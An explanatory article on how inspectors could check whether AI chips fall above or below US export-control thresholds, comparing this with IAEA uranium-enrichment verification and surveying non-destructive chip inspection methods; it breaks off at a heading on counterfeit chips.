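# Checking whether a chip is above or below a hardware limit: teardown, die analysis and performance testing

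## What line would the inspector be checking?

An inspector would check whether a particular computer chip is above or below a numerical limit set by a government or by an agreement between governments. Such limits exist because companies train and run large AI models on the fastest chips. The United States has restricted exports of those chips to China since October 2022, and some proposals for international AI agreements would set similar limits and have inspectors check them.

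The inspector has to decide whether a chip is above or below a set limit. The nearest precedent comes from nuclear safeguards, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure what share of the uranium in a sample is the isotope uranium-235 and compare the result with what the country declared. Enrichment is a single number, whereas American officials have set chip limits based on speed, memory, silicon area, transistor count and manufacturing process, sometimes using two of these at once.

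### What is inside a chip

A transistor is a tiny switch that turns an electric current on or off, and a modern AI chip has tens of billions of them. Manufacturers form the transistors on a disc of silicon and then cut the disc into rectangles, each called a die. A bare die is brittle, so a packaging company mounts it in a package, a housing that protects it and connects it to a circuit board. One package may hold several dies. "The chip" can mean the die or the whole package, so an inspector has to know which one a given limit covers.

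A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with a name such as "7 nm" or "4 nm". The names once related to transistor size but are now labels. A lower number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area.

Most of the work in AI consists of repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding a third, a step called a multiply-accumulate. The circuit that performs it is an arithmetic unit. A regular electrical pulse, the clock, keeps all the units in sync, and clock speed is the number of pulses per second. The chip would reach its peak performance if every unit worked on every pulse, but real programs fall short because units often wait for data.

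High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is meant to shorten the processor's wait for data. It is ordinary working memory (DRAM) stacked vertically beside the processor in the same package, so data travel a short distance over many wires. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre processor from 2024, is typical of chips that use HBM. It has one logic die (a die that computes instead of storing data) and six stacks of HBM, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it on a 4 nm process, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Nvidia's older H100 has the same logic die and five stacks.

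### The limits in force

The American limits come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports. BIS sorts goods into numbered classifications, and advanced AI chips fall under number 3A090. The full wording appears in the February 2025 correction to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a chip factory rule that lawyers call the foundry rule.

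BIS changed the surrounding rules at least three times in 2026. In January it opened a route to licences for China, in April it moved a deadline in the foundry rule, and on 19 November a larger rule on remote access to chips took effect. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the November rule, *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS did not change the technical parameters of the controlled chips, so the 3A090 figures from 2025 still apply. In the table, total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a chip's speed, and performance density is TPP divided by silicon area.

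| Line | What lies above it | What an inspector has to know |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of 5.92 or more | Peak speed; area of the logic dies |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Peak speed; area of the logic dies; whether the seller aims the chip at data centres |
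| 3A090.c | HBM that moves more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre | Memory speed; area of the stack or package |
| Foundry rule | Logic chips from a 16/14 nm or newer process, or with non-planar transistors, unless an exemption applies, such as a count under 30 billion transistors | Process; shape and number of transistors; identity of designer and packager |
| China licence policy (January 2026) | TPP of 21,000 or more, or total DRAM bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s or more | Peak speed; memory speed |
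| Data-centre rule (November 2026) | More than 12,000,000 TPP in total, for customers from China and certain other countries | A sum over many chips; identity of the customers |

### Speed

BIS defines TPP by a formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, which is 16 bits, 8 bits or, on some newer chips, 4 bits. The factor of 2 is there because industry data sheets conventionally count one multiply-accumulate as two operations, so in practice one can multiply the data sheet's figure for operations per second by the bit length. If a chip has several processing units, BIS adds up their values.

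An imaginary chip with 100,000 arithmetic units, each completing one 16-bit multiply-accumulate per clock pulse, performs 150 trillion multiply-accumulates a second when its clock runs at 1.5 billion pulses a second. Its TPP is 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, exactly on the line for 3A090.a. At 1.49 billion pulses a second, the same chip has a TPP of 4,768, which is below the line. So calculating TPP from the hardware requires both the number of units and the clock speed.

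Nvidia's H200 performs up to 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 990 × 16, or 15,840. IFP lists the same chip at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832. The results match apart from rounding because the H200 does twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the strongest Chinese chip at the time of IFP's report, reaches 752 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 12,032. These figures are consistent with IFP's estimate that the H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power.

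Both chips exceed the TPP limit of 4,800 in 3A090.a, the H200 by a factor of 3.3 and the 910C by a factor of 2.5. Both are below 21,000, the limit in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Before January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence for any chip above 4,800 going to China. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip's TPP is under 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is under 6,500 GB/s, and it cites the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The exporter must also meet other conditions, including a check by an independent laboratory before each shipment. The H200 is therefore a controlled chip that qualifies for a more lenient review, so whether it is over the limit depends on which limit is meant.

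When a chip handles several bit lengths, BIS uses the one that gives the highest TPP. This hardly matters for most older chips, but it makes a large difference for Nvidia's GB300. IFP's figures for that chip are 5,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, which give TPPs of 40,000 and 60,000. An inspector who tested it only at 8 bits would understate its TPP by a third. IFP's analysts object that TPP treats operations of different lengths as interchangeable, though few developers have yet found a way to train models with 4-bit arithmetic. That is a fair criticism of TPP as a guide to usefulness, but it doesn't affect whether a chip is above the limit.

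Some processors also skip multiplications by zero, so their makers can advertise a higher speed. BIS ignores this gain and counts only dense calculations, in which the chip does every multiplication.

BIS assumes that a chip's peak rate is the highest one the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. This is convenient for an honest exporter with a published data sheet, but an inspector who suspects that the manufacturer has understated the chip's performance can't rely on the brochure, because its figure is in dispute.

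The data-centre rule of November 2026 also uses TPP, but applies it to a total across chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750 H100s or H200s for this threshold. An inspector who tests one chip can determine only how much that chip adds to the total.

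### Memory and interconnect bandwidth

A fast processor is little use if data reaches it slowly. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that higher DRAM bandwidth lets developers train larger models and use each chip more efficiently. IFP says memory bandwidth is the main factor in how fast a trained model answers queries.

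BIS defines total DRAM bandwidth as the combined rate, in gigabytes per second, at which data move between the chip and all its DRAM. IFP gives 38.4 TB/s for a server with eight H200s. That is 4,800 GB/s per chip, about 26 per cent below the January 2026 limit of 6,500 GB/s. IFP also says the H200 has 50 per cent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, which implies about 3,200 GB/s for the 910C.

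The definition of memory bandwidth includes memory outside the chip package, so ordinary graphics memory soldered onto the circuit board next to the processor counts as well as HBM. The only exception is memory that the chip reaches over its external links, if that memory's bandwidth already counts as interconnect bandwidth. An inspector who receives the package without its board may therefore be missing part of the total.

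Interconnect bandwidth is the total rate at which a chip sends and receives data outside its package. It matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The January 2026 policy sets no numerical limit on it. The applicant must state the chip's bandwidth, and the laboratory must confirm that the actual bandwidth is no higher. The line is therefore the bandwidth the applicant declared, much as in a nuclear inspection.

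HBM shipped separately is controlled under 3A090.c if its bandwidth exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre of stack or package. Current products are well above that limit. Each of the H200's six stacks has a bandwidth of about 800 GB/s, so a stack would have to cover 400 square millimetres to avoid control, and real stacks are far smaller. Once the HBM is in a package whose main function is processing, 3A090.c no longer applies, and BIS judges the package by its speed.

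### Speed per die area

If BIS had limited only the speed of each chip, a designer could divide one powerful processor into several small ones, each of them under 4,800, and sell them together. Performance density closes off much of that route:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The area, in square millimetres, includes every logic die in the package made on a process with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that all leading manufacturers now use. It excludes memory. It also excludes any logic die with older, flat transistors, so a designer can't lower the density by adding a large, cheap die from an older factory.

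The H200's logic die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,840 ÷ 814, or about 19.5. That is more than three times the 5.92 in 3A090.a, and the chip is over the line on either test.

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to fit under the export thresholds. IFP lists it at 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which is a TPP of 2,368, just short of the 2,400 at which the first test in 3A090.b begins. The second test still applies because the TPP is over 1,600, and it requires a density below 3.2. On an 814-square-millimetre die, the size Nvidia uses for this generation, the H20's density is about 2.9, so it passes. With the same TPP on a 700-square-millimetre die, the density would be 3.4 and the chip would need a licence. The H20 therefore complies partly because its die is large, with much of its computing power unused.

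For a data-centre chip with a single die, a TPP of 2,400 is in effect the limit. Between 2,400 and 4,800, a data-centre chip falls outside 3A090 only if its performance density is under 1.6, which at a TPP of 2,400 requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of logic. That is far more than manufacturers can normally make as a single die.

An inspector who knows a chip's speed and area may still be unable to tell whether it is controlled. BIS exempts a chip with a TPP under 4,800 if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres, which keeps ordinary gaming graphics cards outside the rule. Evidence of how a maker designs and markets a chip comes from catalogues and sales contracts. A chip under every limit can also be controlled. IFP points out, for example, that the H20 came to need a licence for China.

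### Transistor count, process and maker

BIS wrote the foundry rule because it had come to doubt what chip designers told foundries, the contract manufacturers such as TSMC that make chips for them. BIS explained in the preamble to the January 2025 rule that a designer might misstate a chip's performance, and that the foundry often could not tell. The contract might forbid the foundry to study the design file, and performance is hard to judge even with the file. A customer could also order modest dies from the foundry and have another company combine them into a powerful package.

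Since 2023, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the 3A090 thresholds. It decided that controls would work better with "verifiable technical metrics" and chose process node and transistor count.

The rule works by presumption. If a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip from a 16/14 nm or newer process, or one with non-planar transistors, it must treat the chip as a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. It can do so in these ways:

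- A designer whom BIS has approved or authorised attests to a TPP and performance density below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other restricted destinations, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved makes the same attestation about the transistor count.

For packages without HBM, the transistor figure rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The rule gives no figure for 2028. If one paragraph is read literally, companies would have to presume that chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors are controlled, which is the reverse of the neighbouring paragraphs. This looks like a drafting error, but an inspector would want it settled before relying on the number. A company may estimate the transistor count by multiplying die area by the transistor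 density the process allows, which tends to give an overestimate.

"Non-planar" describes the transistor's shape. In the older planar design, the channel that carries current lies flat in the silicon, and the gate, the electrode that switches the current, sits on top. In a FinFET, the channel stands up like a fin and the gate wraps around three of its sides. Intel (2026) says it introduced FinFETs in 2011. In their successor, the gate-all-around design, the gate surrounds the channel completely. Intel calls its version RibbonFET.

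An inspector can look for a transistor's shape under an electron microscope. The node is harder to check because "16/14 nm" is a name, and there is no feature of that length to measure. To deal with this, BIS tied its definition to a technical white paper from the engineers' association IEEE, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). BIS called the node "immediately verifiable by the foundry", which is true because the foundry ran the process, but an outside inspector examining the finished chip has to infer it.

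The rest of the evidence is about companies, and in 2026 BIS gave it more weight. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (BIS, 2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approved status from 13 April to 31 December 2026. The November rule then narrowed the ways around the presumption for chips from designers who are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's summary, certain advanced chips from such designers now need a licence for every destination in the world, and designers from some countries, including Israel, cannot qualify as authorised. Two physically identical chips may therefore be on opposite sides of the line because different companies designed them, so an inspector would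 need corporate records as well as laboratory tests to classify them.

### How close real chips come to the line

An inspector who judges a chip to be below the line when it is above it has made a wrong clearance, and a restricted chip gets through. The opposite error is a false alarm, which blocks lawful trade or, under a treaty, leads the inspector to accuse a government that has kept its word. BIS built the foundry rule to lean towards false alarms, since the factory has to treat a chip as controlled until somebody shows that it isn't.

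How often either error occurs depends on how far the chip is from the line. The H200, with a TPP of 15,840, is about 25 per cent below the 21,000 limit, and the Ascend 910C is about 43 per cent below it. AMD's MI325X is one per cent or less below the same limit. It performs about 2.6 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 20,800 to 20,900 depending on the rounding. The H20 is 1.3 per cent below its own limit of 2,400. Both of these small gaps are probably deliberate. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under its threshold, and BIS seems to have set the 2026 threshold so that the MI325X would just fit under it.

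A small gap between a chip's TPP and the limit does no harm where everyone accepts the manufacturer's figure, because 20,900 is less than 21,000. It becomes a problem when an inspector has to measure the chip. Suppose the MI325X's true TPP is 20,900, and the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 per cent. If the inspector simply compares the reading with 21,000, the MI325X will falsely appear to be above the line about one time in three. A chip exactly on the line, which the policy excludes, will be wrongly cleared half the time.

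The inspector could be stricter and clear only chips that measure below about 20,650. The inspector would then wrongly clear a chip exactly at the limit only 5 per cent of the time, but would fail the eligible MI325X 88 per cent of the time. To keep both rates at 5 per cent, the inspector would need a measurement accurate to about 0.15 per cent. For the H20 at its own threshold, the measurement would have to be accurate to about 0.4 per cent. For the H200 against 21,000, a measurement error of 8 per cent would be small enough.

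## How do inspectors establish the enrichment of uranium?

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. About 99.3 per cent of it is uranium-238 and about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment is the share of uranium-235 in the total. It also means the industrial process that raises this share, usually by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) in linked groups of centrifuges called cascades.

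The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets the line between low enriched uranium (LEU) and high enriched uranium (HEU) at 20 per cent by weight. LEU is enriched to less than 20 per cent and includes the fuel of most power reactors, at 3 to 5 per cent. The agency classes HEU, which is enriched to 20 per cent or more, as direct use material, meaning that a state could make a nuclear explosive from it without enriching it further.

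The words "by weight" matter because uranium-235 atoms are slightly lighter than uranium-238 atoms. A sample in which 20.1 per cent of the atoms are uranium-235 is only 19.9 per cent uranium-235 by weight, so it is LEU. Enrichment by weight is a single number, and IAEA inspectors have three main ways of finding it.

### Gamma rays on site

When uranium-235 decays, it gives off gamma rays, most noticeably at an energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV). The inspector places a detector against the uranium's container. Each gamma ray that stops in the detector's crystal produces an electrical pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy. An instrument sorts the pulses by height and counts those at 186 keV.

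The count has to depend on the uranium's enrichment, not its quantity. Uranium is dense enough to absorb most of its own gamma rays, so the detector registers only those from a thin outer layer. If the material is thicker than that layer, the extra uranium doesn't affect the count, which is proportional to the share of uranium-235. The IAEA handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* gives the necessary thickness as 3 mm for uranium metal, 5 mm for fuel pellets and 27.5 mm for oxide powder.

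Inspectors first calibrate the detector on reference material of known enrichment, as the *Standard Test Method for Measurement of 235U Fraction Using Enrichment Meter Principle* prescribes. They also correct for the container wall, which absorbs some of the rays. For a steel cylinder of UF6, they measure the wall's thickness with an ultrasonic gauge. The enrichment measurement takes minutes. Inspectors can skip the wall correction if they use software that analyses a more detailed spectrum, but this works only if the steel is thinner than 10 mm and the uranium's decay products have had time to build up.

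The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the expected errors for gamma-ray measurements and for laboratory analysis of samples. A target value is the error that an ordinary laboratory or inspector should achieve under normal conditions. IAEA analysts start from more than 30 years of their own measurements, paired with the values that states declared, and outside experts review the results. The target values are relative, so a 2 per cent error on uranium enriched to 20 per cent is 0.4 percentage points.

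For a portable cadmium zinc telluride detector, the target value for uranium oxide in a thin steel container is 2.8 per cent at enrichments of 2 to 5 per cent and 1.8 per cent above 20 per cent. For UF6, the values are 3.6 per cent for LEU behind 12.5 mm of steel and 2.1 per cent for HEU behind 6.5 mm of nickel. The method is much less accurate when there is little uranium-235 to detect. For depleted UF6, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium, the error with a sodium iodide detector is about 21 per cent.

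Repeating the measurement reduces only the random part of the error, which averages out over many readings. The systematic part, caused for example by a slightly wrong calibration, is the same every time. For HEU oxide the random part is 1.5 per cent and the systematic part 1.0 per cent, so no number of readings with the same set-up would bring the error below 1.0 per cent.

### Mass spectrometry in a laboratory

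For a more exact measurement, the inspector takes a sample, typically 10 to 20 grams of oxide powder, 5 to 10 grams of UF6, or a single fuel pellet. The sample goes to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria or to a partner laboratory, where chemists dissolve it and put a tiny amount on a metal filament.

Heating the filament turns the uranium into a vapour of charged atoms. A magnet bends the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply, so each isotope lands in its own collector. The ratio of the electric currents in the collectors gives the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238. Lighter atoms leave the filament slightly sooner, which would bias an early reading, so the analysts keep measuring until the whole sample has evaporated.

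The target value for the ratio is 0.14 per cent for LEU and 0.07 per cent for HEU. That is more than ten times better than the portable detector. (Near 20 per cent, the error in the enrichment itself is about a fifth smaller than the error in the ratio.)

A laboratory result applies to the whole container only if the sample matches the rest of the material. Sampling adds an error of 0.05 per cent for oxide powder, 1 per cent for clean scrap and 10 per cent for dirty scrap, which is an uneven mixture of leftovers. A more precise spectrometer would therefore hardly improve the result for dirty scrap.

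### Swipes and single particles

Swipe sampling began in Iraq in the 1990s. According to the IAEA's account, bombing had destroyed a nuclear facility and inspectors could not collect ordinary samples, so they wiped the damaged equipment with cotton towels. Inspectors also found extremely depleted uranium that only electromagnetic separation could have produced, an enrichment technique that, as far as the IAEA knew, nobody still used. After further inspections, Iraq disclosed the enrichment programme behind it.

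The IAEA made environmental sampling a regular measure in 1996. The IAEA's *Detecting nuclear material smaller than a pin* describes inspectors working in pairs, with one handling the swipes and the other the equipment to reduce the risk of contamination. The laboratory relabels the samples so that analysts don't know where they came from, and at least two laboratories then examine them.

In bulk analysis, chemists burn the swipe, dissolve the ash and measure the average enrichment of the uranium. The IAEA's handbook gives an error of 1 to 5 per cent for this measurement. But a few particles of HEU among many of LEU would barely change the average, so laboratories also analyse particles one at a time.

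Traditionally, analysts spread the particles on a plastic film and put it in a reactor. Neutrons split some of the uranium-235 atoms, and the fragments leave tracks in the film that can be seen under a microscope. The analysts pick out the particles with interesting tracks and measure each in a mass spectrometer. The IAEA also has a large geometry secondary ion mass spectrometer, which measures the isotopes in particles about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. Such a particle contains about 10 billion uranium atoms, which weigh roughly four trillionths of a gram.

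According to the IAEA, particle analysis can also show how a plant produced the uranium, whether the uranium has been in a reactor and how old it is. The International Target Values don't cover single particles, so the nearest guide to the error is the figure of 1 to 5 per cent for a whole swipe.

### A sample at 19.5 or 20.5 per cent

A sample enriched to 19.5 per cent is LEU and one enriched to 20.5 per cent is HEU. The table shows how often an inspector would misclassify each by comparing one reading with 20 per cent. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve, with the IAEA's target values as the typical error. The IAEA has gamma-ray target values for enrichments of 2 to 5 per cent and above 20 per cent, but not between them, so the gamma-ray entries for 19.5 per cent are ranges.

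| Measurement | Typical error | 19.5% sample reads as HEU (false alarm) | 20.5% sample reads as LEU (wrong clearance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma rays, oxide in thin steel | 1.8 to 2.8% | 8 to 18% of the time | 9% |
| Gamma rays, UF6 in a cylinder | 2.1 to 3.6% | 11 to 24% | 12% |
| Mass spectrometry, oxide powder | 0.09 to 0.15% | Practically never | Practically never |
| Mass spectrometry, dirty scrap | 10% | 40% | 40% |

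A portable detector can therefore easily tell reactor fuel from bomb material, but it can't reliably show which side of the limit a sample this close to it is on. Its reading would be a reason to send a sample to the laboratory. Half a percentage point is about 17 times the laboratory method's typical error, and the method still correctly classifies at least 95 per cent of samples that are only 0.05 of a point from the limit.

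Laboratories routinely measure uranium enrichment with an accuracy of about 0.15 per cent, which is the accuracy an inspector would need to place AMD's MI325X reliably below its limit.

Swipes are of little use this close to the limit. At about 20 per cent enrichment, a measurement error of 1 to 5 per cent is 0.2 to 1 percentage point. Swipes also collect dust from surfaces, and that dust may not match the uranium in the nearest cylinder. They are much better at detecting a large difference between what a plant has declared and what it has made.

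### The Fordow particles

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), dated 28 February, describes how inspectors found such a difference in January 2023 at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant in Iran. Since November 2022, Iran had been using two linked cascades there to produce uranium that it declared as enriched up to 60 per cent.

On 21 January inspectors arrived unannounced and found the cascades linked in a way "substantially different" from what Iran had declared. Iran said it had made the change on 16 January, after an unannounced inspection earlier that day. On 22 January inspectors took environmental samples where the plant draws off its product, and laboratories found particles enriched to as much as 83.7 per cent.

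Iran replied in a letter of 20 February that "unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels may have occurred" when it started up 60 per cent production in November or while it was replacing a feed cylinder. On 26 February inspectors sampled the cylinder that had been collecting the HEU since November and found that its contents were enriched to no more than 60 per cent.

The particles showed that uranium enriched far above the declared level had reached that part of the plant. Measurement error can't explain the gap of almost 24 points, which is more than five times the typical error even if that error was 5 per cent. Iran was already answering questions about the finding 29 days after inspectors took the samples.

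The particles could not show how much of this uranium there was. The Associated Press' *UN report* noted that the IAEA wrote only of particles, which suggested that Iran was not building a stockpile above 60 per cent. The cylinder result only partly supports this. By 13 February the IAEA had verified 19.2 kg of UF6 from this production. If 100 grams of it had been at 83.7 per cent and the rest at exactly 60, the average would have risen by only 0.12 percentage points, too little to notice without knowing the enrichment of the rest very precisely. Two kilograms would have raised it by about 2.5 points, enough to stand out. The cylinder result also does not cover any gas that operators might have drawn off elsewhere.

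The particles also could not show intent, because a brief surge while operators adjusted the cascades could leave the same dust as a deliberate trial of higher enrichment. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2023) noted that Iran's first answers had not satisfied the IAEA, and discussions were still going on at the end of February. In its next quarterly report, in May 2023, the agency accepted that Iran's explanation was not inconsistent with the information it had and asked no further questions for the time being. Separately, the IAEA had told Iran in January that its failure to report the change to the cascades in advance was inconsistent with its safeguards agreement.

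### Material that nobody has sampled

All three methods require the inspector to be at the right site. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the IAEA's older safeguards system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while under inspection. Many states later gave inspectors wider access under agreements called Additional Protocols, and Baker knows of no major failure of this expanded system. Inspectors still need information about where to look, such as a tip from an intelligence agency.

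The IAEA had information, some of it public since September 2018, that nuclear material and equipment had been stored at Turquzabad, another site in Iran (IAEA, 2023). From November, satellite images showed people scraping and landscaping the ground there. Inspectors took samples in February 2019 and still found particles of processed uranium, including some LEU. Without the earlier information, they would have had no reason to sample the site.

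Inspectors can also lose access. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, and for the next two years the IAEA could not make the visits that the protocol allows. Even at a declared site, inspectors sample only some of the containers. How many they need to sample is a statistical question, and the same question arises with stockpiles of chips.

### Five tests for a chip limit

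Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking rules on AI chips would be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have managed. His argument is mainly about secrecy, cost and legal precedent. It is a separate question whether inspectors can measure any property of a chip as well as they can measure uranium enrichment. Five properties make uranium well suited to inspection, and each can be used to test a proposed chip limit.

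1. Does the limit depend on one physical quantity? For uranium it is a single ratio of weights. Several of the American chip limits combine two quantities, and some also depend on who designed the chip or how the maker markets it.
2. Is the quantity fixed in the material? Half of any amount of uranium-235 is still there after 704 million years, and melting the metal or turning it into a gas doesn't alter its enrichment. A good reading stays valid for as long as nobody processes or mixes the material. An inspector would want to know whether a chip could give one result today and another after a change of settings.
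3. Is it present in every gram? In well-mixed powder, a few grams are enough to characterise a whole drum. Dirty scrap fails this test, and so would a batch of chips that looked alike but differed inside.
4. Can the inspector read it without the owner's help? Uranium emits its gamma rays whether or not the owner cooperates. The inspector needs access to the container, but no password, software or manual from the owner.
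5. Would it take a large plant to change it? Fordow was using up to 1,044 centrifuges of Iran's oldest type to raise uranium from 5 to 20 per cent. Lowering enrichment is far easier, because the owner can simply mix HEU with natural uranium. But the result really is LEU, and the owner needs centrifuges to reverse it. A chip would fail this test if its owner could cheaply lower its performance for the inspection and restore it afterwards.

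## What can be learned without opening the package?

An inspector can learn a good deal about a chip without opening its package, just as IAEA inspectors can measure gamma rays through the wall of a uranium cylinder. The owner gets back a working processor, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars if it is made for a data centre. Electronics companies already inspect chips this way to find manufacturing faults and counterfeit parts. The times in the table are rough and apply to a single package.

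| Step | Equipment | Time | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markings and date code | Good light, microscope | Minutes | Claimed maker, part number and packaging week |
| Size, contacts and weight | Calipers, camera, balance | Minutes | Whether the package matches a data sheet or a genuine example |
| Flat X-ray image | X-ray cabinet | Minutes | Number and layout of dies and memory stacks |
| Computed tomography (CT) | CT scanner, computer to build the 3D image | An hour to a day, depending on detail | Dies stacked on top of each other; die dimensions |
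| Acoustic microscopy | Ultrasonic scanner, water bath | Under an hour | Cracks, gaps between layers, outlines of dies |
| Electronic identifiers | Computer, suitable board, the maker's driver | Minutes, once the chip is installed | Stored model name, serial number and memory size |

### The outside of the package

Most packages carry a logo, a part number and a date code. The code is often four digits for the year and week of packaging, so 2545 means week 45 of 2025. The date helps show whether a company could have bought a part before a ban took effect, as Huawei may have done with the foreign-made memory in its Ascend 910C.

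*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes the research firm SemiAnalysis's teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and the memory mounted above it. One memory package was marked CXDD7JEDM and came from the Chinese memory maker CXMT. Ahmad and Wagner date its packaging to week 45 of 2025, presumably from a date code.

The inspector next measures the package and photographs the solder balls on its underside, which connect it to the circuit board. The results should match the maker's data sheet. For example, another CXMT memory package measures 15.0 by 10.0 by 0.78 mm and has 200 solder balls, according to *CXMT CXDB6CCDM-MA G3 8Gb LPDDR4X Memory Floorplan Analysis* by TechInsights, a commercial chip teardown company.

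Weighing a package can reveal a missing die. A piece of silicon the size of the H200's logic die and about 0.78 mm thick weighs about 1.5 grams, which a laboratory balance would easily detect. The inspector needs a genuine package for comparison, because the lid and the base weigh much more than the silicon.

### X-rays and ultrasound

X-rays pass easily through silicon and plastic, while solder and copper absorb many of them. A flat X-ray image therefore mostly shows the metal in a package, including the solder bumps that connect each die. The bumps form a dense rectangle under each die, so an inspector can count the dies and estimate their size. In a processor with HBM, the memory stacks appear as smaller rectangles beside the logic die.

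A flat image superimposes everything in the package, so two stacked dies can look like one. An inspector who missed a logic die this way would usually calculate too high a performance density. AMD's MI350X has compute dies on top of other active dies, as Ahmad and Wagner point out, and Huawei plans to split logic between stacked dies.

A computed tomography (CT) scanner takes hundreds or thousands of X-ray images as the package rotates, and a computer combines them into a three-dimensional picture that the inspector can slice at any depth. Finer detail needs more images and longer exposures. Data-centre processors are harder to scan than phone chips because their packages are larger and contain more copper.

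An acoustic microscope sends pulses of ultrasound into the package through water and records the echoes. Sound reflects strongly where a solid meets air, so the method is good at finding cracks and layers that have separated. It is less suited to counting the dies in an HBM stack, because each layer reflects some of the sound and little returns from the bottom.

### The CXMT memory

SemiAnalysis scanned the CXMT package with CT. Ahmad and Wagner report that the package held two stacks of four dies. They inferred dimensions for each die that were consistent with a density of about 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre, the known figure for CXMT's G4 process.

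The phone had 16 gigabytes (128 gigabits) of memory. Spread over eight dies, that is 16 gigabits per die, and at 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre each die would cover about 53 square millimetres. TechInsights measured an 8-gigabit die made on CXMT's older G3 process at 44.66 square millimetres, or about 0.18 gigabits per square millimetre. At that density, a 16-gigabit die would cover about 89 square millimetres. Even a crude scan could distinguish the two sizes, so the CT result is good evidence about the memory's generation.

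The evidence about the maker is weaker. According to Ahmad and Wagner, other manufacturers also achieve roughly 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre with their 1z processes, so a die from one of them could be about the same size. The attribution to CXMT therefore depends on the marking on the package. No one had an obvious reason to forge that marking in a phone sold in shops, but a treaty inspector couldn't rule out a motive for forgery.

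An analyst would normally have to open the package to confirm the maker. TechInsights' *CXMT CXDB6CCBM-MAA_die G4 16 Gb LPDDR4X Memory Floorplan Analysis* (2026) identifies the manufacturer and process of a G4 die using optical, X-ray and electron-microscope images. Even then, the die may not carry the maker's name. SemiAnalysis found the letters "SEC" on a Samsung memory die from another version of the phone, but TechInsights found no notable markings on CXMT's G3 dies.

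The 16-gigabyte phones also had memory from different makers, CXMT in some and Samsung in others, although they were the same model. Scanning one phone therefore could not show who made the memory in the rest.

### Electronic identifiers

A driver is the software that a computer's operating system uses to control a processor. When the chip is installed and running, an inspector can use the driver to read its model name, serial number and memory size and compare them with its markings. This requires power, cooling, a compatible board and usually the manufacturer's software, so the owner's cooperation matters far more than it does for an X-ray.

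The stored identifiers may also be false. Some come from firmware, the software held on the board or chip, which a skilled owner may be able to rewrite. *Counterfeit GeForce graphics cards*, a report by the German technology outlet heise online, noted that nobody knew whether the fraudsters could fool GPU-Z, a program that displays a card's details. The cards no longer worked, so GPU-Z could not read them.

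Nvidia's recent data-centre processors offer a stronger check. Nvidia stores a unique secret key in each chip at the factory, and the chip can use it to sign a message that others can verify against Nvidia's records. Someone who copied the model name into another chip's firmware could not produce the signature. But the inspector would have to trust Nvidia, and a government that controlled its own chipmaker could decide which identity each chip received.

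### Relabelled and counterfeit chips

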